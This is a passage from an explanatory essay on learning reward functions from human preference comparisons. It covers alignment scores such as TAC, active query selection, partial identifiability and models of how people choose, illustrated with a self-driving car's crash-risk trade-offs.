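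The Soft-TAC curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a pair that the reward ranks confidently but wrongly has almost no influence on training. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss, such pairs still have a strong influence. The researchers compared the two losses in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, using 1,429 pairs of drives labelled by lap time. Cross-entropy gave progress along the track a weight of about 0.5, while Soft-TAC gave it about 7. The agents trained with Soft-TAC were about seven seconds a lap faster, though each method had only three runs. On the lunar lander, Soft-TAC reached a success rate of 0.72 and cross-entropy 0.60, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63).

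Giving less weight to answers that the reward function keeps failing to fit helps when those answers are mistakes. It could be dangerous when a dataset contains only one comparison about crashes and the reward function starts out badly wrong on it, because training might then leave that error in place.

Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, as α goes to infinity, a reward function minimizes this training objective if and only if it is "human-aligned". They assume that the person's answers contain no errors or cycles and that at least one reward function of the chosen form agrees with all of them. They call the objective *complete* because it leaves out no human-aligned reward function, and *minimal* because any simpler version would let misaligned ones appear optimal.

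"Human-aligned" still means only that the reward function agrees with every comparison in the dataset, giving the preferred trajectory a strictly higher return. "Complete" describes the set of solutions, not the ordering or the alignment. If the dataset contains only two comparisons, "arriving beats parked" and "parked beats crashing", and α is 1, as in the experiments, the loss is about two billionths whether a crash is worth −50 or −9,990. The theorem gives no reason to choose between those values, and it doesn't apply to pairs outside the dataset.

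The theorem does not cover ties either. If the stakeholder calls two routes equally good, she prefers neither, so no reward can meet the strict condition and the set of human-aligned rewards is empty. In training, a tied pair adds the same amount to the loss whatever the two returns are, so her indifference has no effect on the learned reward.

According to a second theorem, Soft-TAC still has the same best solution when some answers are mistaken, as long as the error rate stays below a certain limit, which is two-thirds when there are three possible labels. This is an advantage over cross-entropy, which has no such guarantee. But the theorem concerns the distribution from which the comparisons are drawn, not the dataset, so "human-aligned" now means agreement with probability 1 on pairs from that distribution. If the developer samples only clips of careful driving, even unlimited data won't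 test how the reward ranks a crash.

### How the choice of pairs changes the score

A developer who sees the score of 0.67 in the driving example might lower the return of a crash from −50 to −100. The 90/10 trip then has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, just below the parked car, and the reward matches the stakeholder's preferences on all six pairs. The reward with a crash at −9,990 also matches all six, so both rewards score 1.

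Nobody has asked about a trip with a 1% chance of a crash. Under the first reward, its expected return is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, so the car sets out. Under the second, it is 9.9 − 99.9 = −90, so the car stays parked. The stakeholder who accepts at most one crash in a thousand trips would also keep the car parked. Adding this trip to the ranking makes ten pairs, and the first reward's score falls to 0.8.

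Other choices of pairs can move the score much further. With a crash at −100, the reward ranks a gamble above the parked car until the chance of a crash reaches one in eleven, while the stakeholder's own limit is one in a thousand. The reward therefore wrongly ranks every gamble between those two risks above the parked car. It scores 1 if the developer compares the parked car with ten gambles that are all riskier than one in eleven, −1 if all ten are between the two limits, and 0 if there are five of each.

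Easy pairs can also hide a serious error. The original reward, with a crash at −50, scores 0.67 because it gets one pair in six wrong. If the developer adds 94 pairs comparing a safe arrival with some kind of crash, the score rises to 0.98, but the car still takes the 90/10 trip.

This can happen without any intention to flatter the reward, because good qualities tend to occur together. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) analyses the case of a reward that depends on two features, such as how truthful a language model's answer is and how well it follows instructions. Pairs in which one answer is better on both features do not help to determine the weights, since any positive weights rank them the same way. The informative pairs are those in which each answer is better on one feature. If the features are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

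1/2 − arcsin(ρ) / π.

Instruction-following and truth rank half of all pairs in opposite orders when the two features are uncorrelated, but only 14% when their correlation is 0.9. At that correlation, a reward that counts only instruction-following would have a TAC of about 0.71 in a large sample when compared with a person who cares only about truth. With uncorrelated features, its TAC would be about 0.

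Muslimani and colleagues warn that trajectories from one region of the environment can miss faults elsewhere, and they recommend choosing trajectories that differ in kind. In Hungry-Thirsty, they took equal numbers from agents that did badly, moderately and well. They then ranked 54 reward functions by their scores on small sets of trajectories and compared these rankings with the one from 1,200 trajectories. Over 50 draws, the average rank correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. Even at 0.83, roughly nine in ten pairs of reward functions stay in the same order, which is good enough for a first selection. But the test compares a small sample with a larger one in a tiny environment, so it can't reveal errors about behaviour missing from both samples.

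A reward function can also score well on whole trajectories but be wrong about individual steps. *LEMUR* (2026) reports that on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one method achieved a higher TAC than the paper's own method, although the first method's reward matched the true reward much less well from state to state. Errors in individual steps may cancel out over the trajectories tested and then reappear when an agent combines the steps differently.

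TAC can also be tested on whether it predicts which reward will train the better agent. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write reward functions for a racing game and a second model compare the resulting agents. TAC predicted the preferred agent clearly better than chance only after about 100 comparisons. Their system collected at most 40 in a run, so they concluded that using TAC to filter out bad rewards had probably helped little. The figure of 100 may be too low, because the smaller samples came from the same 400 comparisons used to check the predictions.

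### The case for a limited claim

Supporters of this position can accept all of these examples. A score is a claim about particular pairs, and anyone with the reward function and the stakeholder's answers can recalculate it. A critic who thinks the pairs were too easy can add the trip with a 1% chance of a crash and show that the score drops. Two developers can also compare their rewards on the same pairs without agreeing on what a perfect reward would be.

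The same approach works when the reference is a known reward rather than a person. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses TAC to compare learned rewards with the environment's built-in reward on trajectories from training. PEBBLE, an established method, scores 0.88 on a running task and 0.35 on a task where a humanoid figure has to stand. The paper states the task and the source of the trajectories, so a reader can see that neither score measures how well the method works in general.

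This defence works only if the developer publishes the pairs, or at least how they were chosen, along with the score. Without that information, "TAC = 0.98" is no easier to check than "perfectly aligned". If the pairs are a random sample, statistics can also give an upper limit on how often the reward's ranking is likely to differ from the preferences on further pairs from the same source, but not on pairs from elsewhere.

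It is sound to claim alignment only for the comparisons tested, but this rule is less useful for deciding whether to let the car drive, because the car will face gambles that nobody tested. The reward function that scores a crash at −100 matches the stakeholder's preferences on all six original pairs, yet a car maximizing it would take her on a trip with a 5% chance of a crash. To predict her view of that trip from her earlier answers, the developer needs an assumption that connects them, such as the axioms of expected utility.

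## The view that a few well-chosen comparisons are enough

If a stakeholder's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, their preference about the trip with a 5% chance of a crash depends only on the utility of staying parked, which a developer can find with a handful of questions. On this view, sparse data can be enough if the developer knows the form of the reward and picks the questions well.

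### Ten questions about a parked car

If a crash has a utility of 0 and an arrival a utility of 1, the ranking "arrive, then parked, then crash" only places the utility of staying parked between 0 and 1. To narrow this range, we can ask the stakeholder whether she would rather stay parked or take a trip with a 50% chance of arrival and a 50% chance of a crash. If she would rather stay parked, staying parked has a utility above 0.5, and we next ask about a trip with a 75% chance of arrival. Each answer halves the range, so its width is about 0.001 after ten questions and about 0.000001 after twenty.

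The stakeholder who accepts at most one crash in a thousand trips stays parked when the risk is one in two, one in four and so on down to one in 512. At the tenth question, with a risk of one in 1,024, she sets out, so her limit lies between those last two risks. With returns of 10 for arriving and 0 for staying parked, the return of a crash must be between −10,230 and −5,110. Every value in that range keeps the car parked when the risk is 5%, although nobody asked her about that trip. Ten more questions narrow the range to between −9,995 and −9,986.

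A width of 0.001 is coarse because the risk she tolerates is also 0.001, so ten answers fix her limit only to within a factor of two. Stricter limits take longer to find. Someone who tolerates one collision per million kilometres, on trips of 10 km, accepts about one crash in 100,000 trips. Her first sixteen answers would all be "stay parked", the same as those of someone who never lets the car drive. The developer would need twenty questions to know her limit to within about 10%.

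Spacing the questions by ratio is quicker. If the limit lies somewhere between one in ten and one in ten million, the first question should use a risk of one in 10,000, and ten questions chosen this way leave an uncertainty of about 1.4%. If the developer instead picked the chances of arrival at random, narrowing the range even to a width of 0.001 would take a thousand questions or more.

### From one number to many weights

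The same idea extends to real drives if the return is a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, or *features*. Suppose the only features are time and tolls. The stakeholder pays $4 to save ten minutes, so a minute is worth more than 40 cents to her. She refuses to pay $8 for the same saving, so a minute is worth less than 80 cents. The *feasible set* contains every reward function of the assumed form that is consistent with her answers so far, here every exchange rate between 40 and 80 cents a minute. Paying $3 to save ten minutes is worthwhile under all of these reward functions, so there is no need to ask her about it. Paying $6 is worthwhile under some but not others, which makes it a *contested comparison*.

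With more features, the weights form a list w, and each trajectory has a list Φ of feature totals. If she prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, then

w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0,

where the dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding up the results. The pair of trajectories divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary, and her answer rules out everything on one side of it. The side that remains is called a *half-space*, and after several answers the feasible set is a region with flat walls. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so n features leave n − 1 numbers to find. The parked car fits the same scheme: the features are the probabilities of the three outcomes, and each boundary is a point on the interval from 0 to 1.

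Shi and Knox choose the questions with a *cutting-plane method*, a technique from convex optimization. At each stage, a program computes a central point of the feasible set, which in one version is the point where the product of the distances to all the walls is greatest. It then constructs two trajectories whose boundary passes through that point, so that either answer removes a large part of the set. The trajectories need not come from recorded drives, because any two lists of feature totals will work if their difference points in the right direction. The developer can therefore ask "would you rather" questions with exactly the numbers required.

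The number of questions is of order n log κ, where κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the tolerance. With n = 8 weights, an initial size of 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, κ is 8,000 and n log₂ κ is about 104. The actual number could be several times larger or smaller, because the bound omits a constant factor. It grows slowly as the tolerance shrinks, and a tolerance ten times finer adds only about 27 to the 104. But the argument depends on the volume that each answer removes, and a region can lose nearly all its volume while staying long in one direction. A developer who needs every weight within tolerance would also need to check how far apart the remaining candidate weights are.

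Shi and Knox report no experiments with people or simulated agents. They assume that the reward is linear (a weighted sum of features), that whoever answers the questions answers correctly, and that the developer can construct any pair of trajectories.

### Trips that exist only as numbers

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) built a similar system called EARS. They tested it on three simulated tasks in which trying out bad policies for real would be costly or dangerous: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetes patient and controlling a fleet of autonomous vehicles on a highway. EARS needs no runs of the task. Two language models, one acting as the stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, first discuss the task and write a small set of features, with a likely range for each. A program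 then generates *imagined trajectories*, which are lists of feature totals picked at random within those ranges.

If the answers contain no errors, EARS finds contested comparisons with linear programming, an efficient way to maximize or minimize a weighted sum under linear constraints. For each candidate pair, it computes the smallest and largest difference in return across all feasible rewards. If one is negative and the other positive, the pair is contested, and its score is the gap between them. Otherwise, the score is 0. EARS then asks the stakeholder to compare the pair with the highest score.

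In the toll example, saving ten minutes for $6 is worth between −$2 and $2, for a score of 4. Saving ten minutes for $3 is worth between $1 and $5. That range is just as wide, but the score is 0 because the offer is worth taking under every feasible reward. Saving an hour for $36 scores 24, so the rule favours high-stakes pairs whose ranking depends on which feasible reward is used. To keep the questions readable, the two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features. When answers are noisy, EARS instead picks the pair on which the predictions of ten fitted reward models differ most.

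Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose two reward functions for EARS to recover in each task and measured success by the TAC over 500 simulated trajectories. From 2,000 noisy simulated answers, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic rewards, 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin rewards, and 0.90 on a traffic reward that counts only speed. They also gave a language model a very detailed description of each reward and had it write the function directly. Those functions scored 0.21 and 0.84 on insulin and 1.00 on traffic speed. EARS therefore did much better on the first insulin reward, where the description failed, and slightly worse on the second and on traffic speed.

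In another test, a language model answered the questions from the kind of description a careful person might write. EARS then scored 0.85 and 0.89 on insulin, but close to 0 on the second traffic reward, which also accounts for safe distances.

EARS used two thousand answers, which is more than a few, but methods that learned from actual simulator runs needed at least as many. The choice of features made a larger difference. Without the discussion between the language models, and with the raw observations as features, the insulin scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07 with the same number of answers, because the program's questions were about quantities unrelated to the goal.

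The simulated stakeholder also made the task easier than a person would. The true rewards apply to individual steps, so they can't be used to score an imagined trajectory, which is only a list of totals. The researchers therefore fitted a substitute that scored imagined trajectories using EARS's own features, and they fitted it to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they used for evaluation. The substitute's preferences could not reflect anything the features left out.

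### Checking an agent with six questions

Checking a reward function may take even fewer comparisons than learning one. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares the check to a driving test. The examiner knows the right answers and wants the shortest list of questions that separates aligned robots from misaligned ones. The paper counts a robot as aligned if every policy that is best under its reward is also best under the person's reward. This is the weaker requirement, which doesn't rank the other policies.

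The person's reward determines which actions are best in each state. For each best action and each worse alternative, the robot's weights must lie in the half-space that favours the best action. Most of these conditions follow from others, so removing the redundant ones leaves a short test. In one example, a robot crosses a small island, gaining 50 points at the goal and losing 1 for each square of land and 50 for each square of water. Two comparisons are enough to verify any robot that maximizes a weighted sum of these features. One checks that it prefers reaching the goal to wandering on, and the other checks that it prefers land to water. These comparisons test only the trade-offs that determine the best route across this island.

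Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments with the same states and reward. Each query reveals the robot's entire policy in a specially designed environment, so it provides far more information than a comparison between two trips.

In a driving simulation, the examiner did not have to write down the reward. A program instead collected up to 100 comparisons from a simulated person and derived a test from them. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of these had only six questions. A pilot study with answers from real people produced a test that was right 72% of the time. The six-question test can be reused quickly on another car, but creating it can require up to 100 comparisons.

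A short test also depends on the robot being rational, meaning that it always picks an action that is best under some reward. Brown and colleagues prove that if the examiner can only watch a robot act, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment, because a robot that picks its actions at random might happen to pick a good one every time.

### Features that nobody thought of

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the person and the robot share the same features and that the reward is linear in them. If the reward lacks a feature the stakeholder cares about, it can't represent that preference, as with the jerky ride in the example from Knox and colleagues. If her answers reflect the missing feature, the omission can also distort the weights on the other features.

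Suppose every fast route in her town is winding, and she gets carsick. She turns down a route that would save ten minutes at no extra toll. A developer who records only time and tolls concludes that a minute is worth nothing to her, and all her answers fit this conclusion. The car then takes the slow road even in a city with a straight motorway. Asking her more questions about routes in her town would make the developer more certain of the wrong weight. If the questions are instead about imagined trajectories described only by minutes and dollars, she either ignores bends or guesses how many there are.

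Shi and Knox's framework is meant to prevent omissions before anyone is asked about weights. The developer lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to "minimize time". The developer then finds a way to measure each fundamental objective and removes redundant measurements. This is a sensible approach, but flaws in the list carry over to the result.

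As an illustration, they suggest measuring peak acceleration or jerk for the objective of minimizing collisions. But a car that hits a cyclist may slow down no more sharply than one that brakes hard to miss him, so a reward that relied on this measurement could not reliably tell the two apart, whatever weight the measurement had.

Brown and colleagues reply that robots can now detect when their features fail to explain a person's input, and then request input about what is missing. They add that a test based on imperfect features can still be useful if some combination of them comes close to the person's reward. The first reply works only when the person's answers contradict one another, which the carsick passenger's answers do not.

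*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with a related but easier problem, in which the feature is on the list but the person taught it badly. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The method sorts features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the question whose answer should most reduce the remaining uncertainty, which is usually about a poorly taught feature.

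In simulation, the behaviour ranked best under the learned reward scored higher on the true reward with this method than with standard question selection. The average gain was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, and the largest gain was 30.8%, after four. In a study with 12 people, the method also gave better results than the standard one, and telling participants which feature to focus on improved the results further. The researchers had told participants what the robot should aim for and given the program the correct sorting of features, so the study tested the method's questions but not its ability to sort the features itself.

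In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, directing attention with explanations helped at first but then made the learned reward worse, because answers about one feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. The method also still produces no questions about features missing from the list.

### When the reward is not a weighted sum

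Suppose the stakeholder refuses to pay $4 to cut a trip from twenty minutes to ten, but gladly pays $8 to cut one from sixty minutes to fifty, because long drives make her back ache. Her first answer implies that a minute saved is worth less than 40 cents and her second implies that it is worth more than 80 cents, so no single weight on time fits both.

The usual reply is that a feature can be any function of what happens. Adding "minutes beyond fifty" as a second feature makes the reward a weighted sum again. Brown and colleagues point out that features can come from a neural network in which only the last layer is linear. This answers the mathematical objection, but someone or something still has to find the right feature, and the number of questions grows with the number of features.

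*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) instead searches for a neural-network reward within a small space. Its algorithm first trains a network on an initial set of answers and records how the network's parameters change. It then extracts a few main directions of change from this record and uses all later questions only to locate the reward along them. This approach still assumes a simple form, because it relies on the first answers to reveal the directions that matter. That assumption is doubtful if none of those answers involved a crash.

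A developer can discover that the reward function's form is wrong only by asking questions that could expose the error. Shi and Knox's method never produces conflicting answers, which they count as an advantage, but this is because it asks only about contested comparisons, where either answer is compatible with some feasible reward. After the stakeholder refuses to pay $4 for ten minutes, the method treats her refusal to pay $8 as settled, so it never asks the question that could bring up her back. A developer could check for such errors by also asking about some comparisons that the feasible set already settles. If her answers repeatedly contradict the predictions, then the features, the linear form or some of her earlier answers are wrong.

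### Mistaken answers and unfamiliar risks

Halving an interval is efficient because each answer rules out half of the remaining range, but a wrong answer rules out the half that contains the true value. Suppose the stakeholder answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, so that one answer in twenty is wrong. The chance that twenty answers are all correct is only 36%. If she mistakenly accepts a risk of one in 32 at the fifth question, the search continues between one in 32 and one in 16. She then answers "stay parked" to every later question, and the estimate settles at one in 32, about thirty times her real limit.

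An easy way to reduce such mistakes is to ask each question three times and take the majority answer. This raises the chance of twenty correct results to 86%, if the mistakes are independent, and takes sixty questions, still far fewer than a thousand. If the estimate keeps moving towards the boundary set by a single answer, that answer may be wrong, and the developer can ask the question again. The developer can also keep a probability for each possible set of weights, as Merker and colleagues do, so that later answers can outweigh an early mistake.

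Hesitation between nearly equal options does less harm. If a crash has a return of −9,990, a trip with a one in 1,024 chance of crashing has an expected return of about 0.23. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the stakeholder would choose that trip over leaving the car parked only 56% of the time. If she gives the wrong answer, the estimate of her risk limit will be one in 1,024 instead of one in 1,000, an error of about 2%.

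A harder problem is that people may be unable to answer the most useful questions accurately. Few people have a feel for the difference between a risk of one in 512 and one in 1,024, yet the return assigned to a crash depends on it. If the stakeholder consistently misjudges small risks, repeating the question reproduces the error.

Rephrasing the question can help. For example, someone who makes 500 trips a year could be asked to choose between about one crash a year and one every two years. Shi and Knox also suggest rounding the numbers or moving the trajectories closer to familiar ones. These changes may shift the boundary away from the centre of the feasible set, so each answer may remove less of it, but making the question understandable to her is worth a slight loss of efficiency.

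EARS raises a similar difficulty. It draws each feature independently, so an imagined trajectory can combine totals that no real policy would produce, such as very few critical cases in a pandemic without restrictions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge such combinations meaningfully, and propose a study with domain experts. Until there is evidence on this, the small numbers of questions in the theory apply to an ideal respondent. For the car, a developer could ask about realistic trips first and use extreme gambles only where those answers leave an important comparison contested.

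## The view that preference data always leave several rewards standing

A developer can shrink the feasible set quickly with well-chosen questions, but whether enough of them would shrink it to the stakeholder's own reward depends on what she compares. If she compares only trips whose outcomes are certain, even a million error-free answers will fit a reward of −50 for a crash as well as one of −9,990.

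Economists say that data *partially identify* a quantity when even an unlimited supply narrows it down only to a set of values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out this set for the main kinds of data in reward learning. They treat each kind of data as a function that maps a reward to everything a person with that reward would answer or do. Rewards that map to the same answers and actions belong to the same set, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

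### What each kind of data cannot detect

For each kind of data, the table lists the changes to a reward that would go undetected even with unlimited data. A *fragment* is any stretch of a trajectory. *Level shaping* is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every start state, which shifts all returns by the same amount.

| Data | Changes the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least level shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and any change to steps the agent can never reach |
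| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least multiplying by a positive number and any change to impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps single steps in the same order and leaves zero at zero |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Level shaping and any change to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Any change to impossible steps |
| Comparisons of lotteries | Level shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and any change to unreachable steps |
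| Demonstrations by an expert who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal wherever the expert goes |
| Demonstrations by an expert who acts better more often than worse | Shaping with any potentials, any change to unreachable steps, and moving reward between the possible results of an action |

The first row includes "at least" because Skalse and colleagues left the full list open. The car example shows that the list has more entries, since lowering the crash from −50 to −9,990 is neither shaping nor multiplication but keeps the three trips in the same order. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a similar example, a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a coin toss that either loses 10 points or wins some positive amount. Error-free comparisons of the three outcomes give the same results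 whether a win is worth 9 or 11, but the toss is a bad bet at 9 and a good one at 11.

Comparisons of lotteries close this gap. Rewards consistent with these comparisons may assign different values to trajectories, but they rank every lottery over reachable trajectories the same way.

Noisy answers are more informative than perfect ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a stakeholder who picks one trip over another 73% of the time reveals that the trips' returns differ by 1 point, while one who never errs reveals only which trip is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise and on an unlimited supply of answers.

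In the car example, nobody will ever collect enough answers to tell a crash at −50 from one at −9,990. Under the formula, the stakeholder would pick the crash over the parked car about once in 5 × 10²¹ tries if the crash is at −50, and even less often if it is at −9,990. Intermediate outcomes, such as a scratched door or a broken arm, would help. If each were 5 points worse than the last, she would pick the worse of two neighbours about once in 150 tries. But it would take ten such steps to get from the parked car to a crash at −50, and almost 2,000 to get to one at −9,990. Ten questions about gambles would distinguish the two values with far less effort.

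Demonstrations are limited in a different way, because an expert who always makes the best choice doesn't show how much worse the alternatives are. If she leaves the car parked whenever the risk of a crash is 10%, the return of a crash could be anything below −90.

### A reward that works on one road only

An expert who sometimes errs reveals more about the reward than one who never does, because she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. But her choices do not reveal how the value of an action is divided among its possible results.

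Suppose a driver's reward is 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, and that she drives only on a road with a 10% risk of a crash. Her expected reward for setting out is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. If her reward were instead −1 for arriving and 49 for crashing, with staying parked still at 0, it would be 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 49 = 4. She would set out equally often under either reward, so watching her on this road can't show whether she wants to arrive or to crash.

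The confusion does no harm as long as the car stays on this road, because setting out is the better choice under both rewards. On a safer road with a 1% risk of a crash, setting out is worth 9.4 under her real reward and −0.5 under the reversed one, so a car with the reversed reward stays parked. On a road where half of all trips end in a crash, setting out is worth −20 under her real reward and 24 under the reversed one, so the same car sets out.

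Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between the training environment and a new one. Then, for any expected value, there is a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The difference can be small, as between a simulator and a real road. The proof requires that the reward for a step can depend on where the step leads, as a penalty for crashes does.

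Preference data also don't determine the reward for steps that can't occur in the training environment. A reward learned in a town without level crossings may assign any number to stopping on the tracks, and the developer finds out only when the car drives somewhere with crossings.

Developers can reduce the ambiguity by combining data sources that fail to rule out different rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that this always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. A single comparison of arriving with crashing rules out the reversed reward, but not a reward of 5 for arriving and −5 for crashing, which also gives the trip an expected reward of 4. If the developer knows how noisy the expert's choices are, watching her on a second road with a different risk would determine both rewards, because it would give two equations for the two unknowns.

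### Identical comparisons, opposite goals

Ambiguity can also reverse a goal in the environment where the reward was learned. Imagine that a car is ten steps from its destination and that there are two possible rewards, both of which stop when it arrives. One gives −1 per step, which favours arriving quickly, and the other gives +1, which favours never arriving. The stakeholder compares three-step clips that stop short of the destination. Every clip has a return of −3 under the first reward and 3 under the second. Both rewards therefore imply that she will find any two clips equally good, so no such comparison can favour one reward over the other.

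An agent trained on the first reward takes the shortest route, for a return of −10, while one trained on the second circles the block forever because it gains a point for every step it delays.

More generally, adding the same number c to the reward for every step adds 3c to the return of each clip, and the two additions cancel when the learner subtracts one return from the other. Knox and colleagues show that noise in the answers doesn't help distinguish the two rewards, because each answer has the same probability under both.

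Comparing clips of different lengths can distinguish the two rewards. If one clip stops after two steps and another after three, the first reward gives them −2 and −3, so the stakeholder should pick the shorter clip 73% of the time. Under the second reward, she should pick it 27% of the time. Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of any length, which is why their table entry for noisy comparisons of fragments doesn't include this ambiguity. The two papers' results are consistent because they cover different sets of comparisons.

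Researchers often avoid the problem by making every episode last the same number of steps, but real drives vary in length. In simulated delivery tasks that end on success or failure, Knox and colleagues found that learning from sums of rewards performed extremely poorly until they added a makeshift correction.

Rewards learned for language models have a related ambiguity, because adding 5 points to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves all comparisons between those responses unchanged. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that preference data generally have no unique best-fitting reward until someone fixes the reward of one reference answer. The choice of reference doesn't affect which response to a prompt scores highest, but it matters if a developer compares scores across prompts.

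### What a person's choice is evidence of

So far, the stakeholder has judged a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it, but people may well judge clips differently. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains nothing bad yet, so its partial return can be higher, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

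Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to a clip's *regret*, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. When chance plays no part, the formula is

regret = value of the start − (rewards in the clip + value of the end),

where the value of a state is the return the car would collect from there by driving as well as possible. Suppose the first clip starts on a safe stretch worth 10, gains 3 points for speed and ends where a crash worth −50 is certain. Its regret is 10 − (3 − 50) = 57. The second starts in a dangerous position worth 3, loses 5 points for the scrape and ends in safety, worth 8. Its regret is 3 − (−5 + 8) = 0, so the model predicts that people prefer it.

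When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret measures the quality of the decision, not the luck. Suppose the stakeholder sees a car take the 90/10 trip and arrive unharmed, and then sees a car stay parked. If she judges the outcomes, she picks the arrival, and her answer contains no information about risk. But the trip was reckless, so she picks the parked car if she judges the decisions. A learner that assumes her preferences follow partial return would wrongly conclude from this second answer that she would rather not arrive.

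Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one, even if the answers contain no noise and the learner doesn't know the discount factor. The result doesn't cover the ranking of the other policies, so the reward may still fall short of complete alignment.

To find out how people choose, researchers recruited participants online for a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. The participants learned these amounts, practised, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They also left out the answer "can't tell", so the data don't record any pairs that participants found incomparable.

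On answers held back for testing, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%. Neither predicts individual answers well, although answers of "same" keep the loss up under any model. With fewer than about 100 training preferences, regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than partial return, and with about 180 or more, both always did. The comparison favoured partial return, since the researchers had collected some of the pairs purely to help it. Without those pairs, its agents did worse than agents that moved at random. The game involved no chance, so it can't show whether people judge a risky decision or its result.

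One weakness of the regret model is that it assumes the person knows how the environment works. Suppose the stakeholder prefers a clip in which the car turns into a lane, because she thinks the lane leads to a bridge, but the bridge closed last year. If the learner has an up-to-date map and assumes she knows about the closure, it can explain her choice only by a reward for being in the lane. With that reward, the car drives into the dead end and stays there.

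*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) suggests a model that separates such beliefs from goals. It scores a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip and the person's possibly mistaken estimate of the rewards that will follow. The learner fits both parts, then keeps the rewards and discards the estimates. It can separate them because a reward counts whenever the car passes through a place, while an estimate counts only where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same place, the estimates cancel and only the rewards can explain the choice.

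In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, this method recovered the same reward from two artificial people with the same goal, one of whom wrongly believed that a robot could leave through one wall and re-enter through the opposite one. It took roughly 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward's range, far more than most people would make.

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether unlimited data guarantee an aligned reward if the learner knows how the environment works.

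| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | yes, in that environment | yes, in that environment | yes, in that environment |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions, but its guarantee holds only if the person imagines that nothing in a clip permanently changes long-run outcomes. That condition fits the car example poorly because a fatal crash clearly would.

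### Preferences and mistakes

The results of Marklund and Van Roy imply that a person who judges clips by regret gives exactly the same answers as a person who judges them by partial return and has a different reward, one that penalizes each step by its regret. A developer therefore can't tell from the answers alone which of these two models of choice is right.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann stated the problem in general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. Many pairs of reward and planner produce the same behaviour. A stakeholder who leaves the car parked may dislike crashes and choose well, love crashes and always choose the option she likes least, or want nothing in particular and act from habit. All three explanations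 can fit everything she does in every environment, so watching her on more roads does not help here, though it did with the reversed reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest explanation isn't enough to identify a person's reward, even though it seems contrived to suppose that she loves crashes and always chooses badly. Turning "maximize this reward" into "minimize the opposite reward" adds almost nothing to the length of a description. Another very short explanation is that the person is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do whatever she does. An accurate description of a real person is probably longer, because it has to separate her wishes from her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them.

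The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the stakeholder picks the better option more often than not, which rules out the implausible reading that she loves crashes. More ordinary ambiguities are harder to dismiss. A stakeholder who refuses the motorway may dislike speed or overestimate the danger. The car should respect a dislike and perhaps correct an overestimate, but her refusals look the same in both cases.

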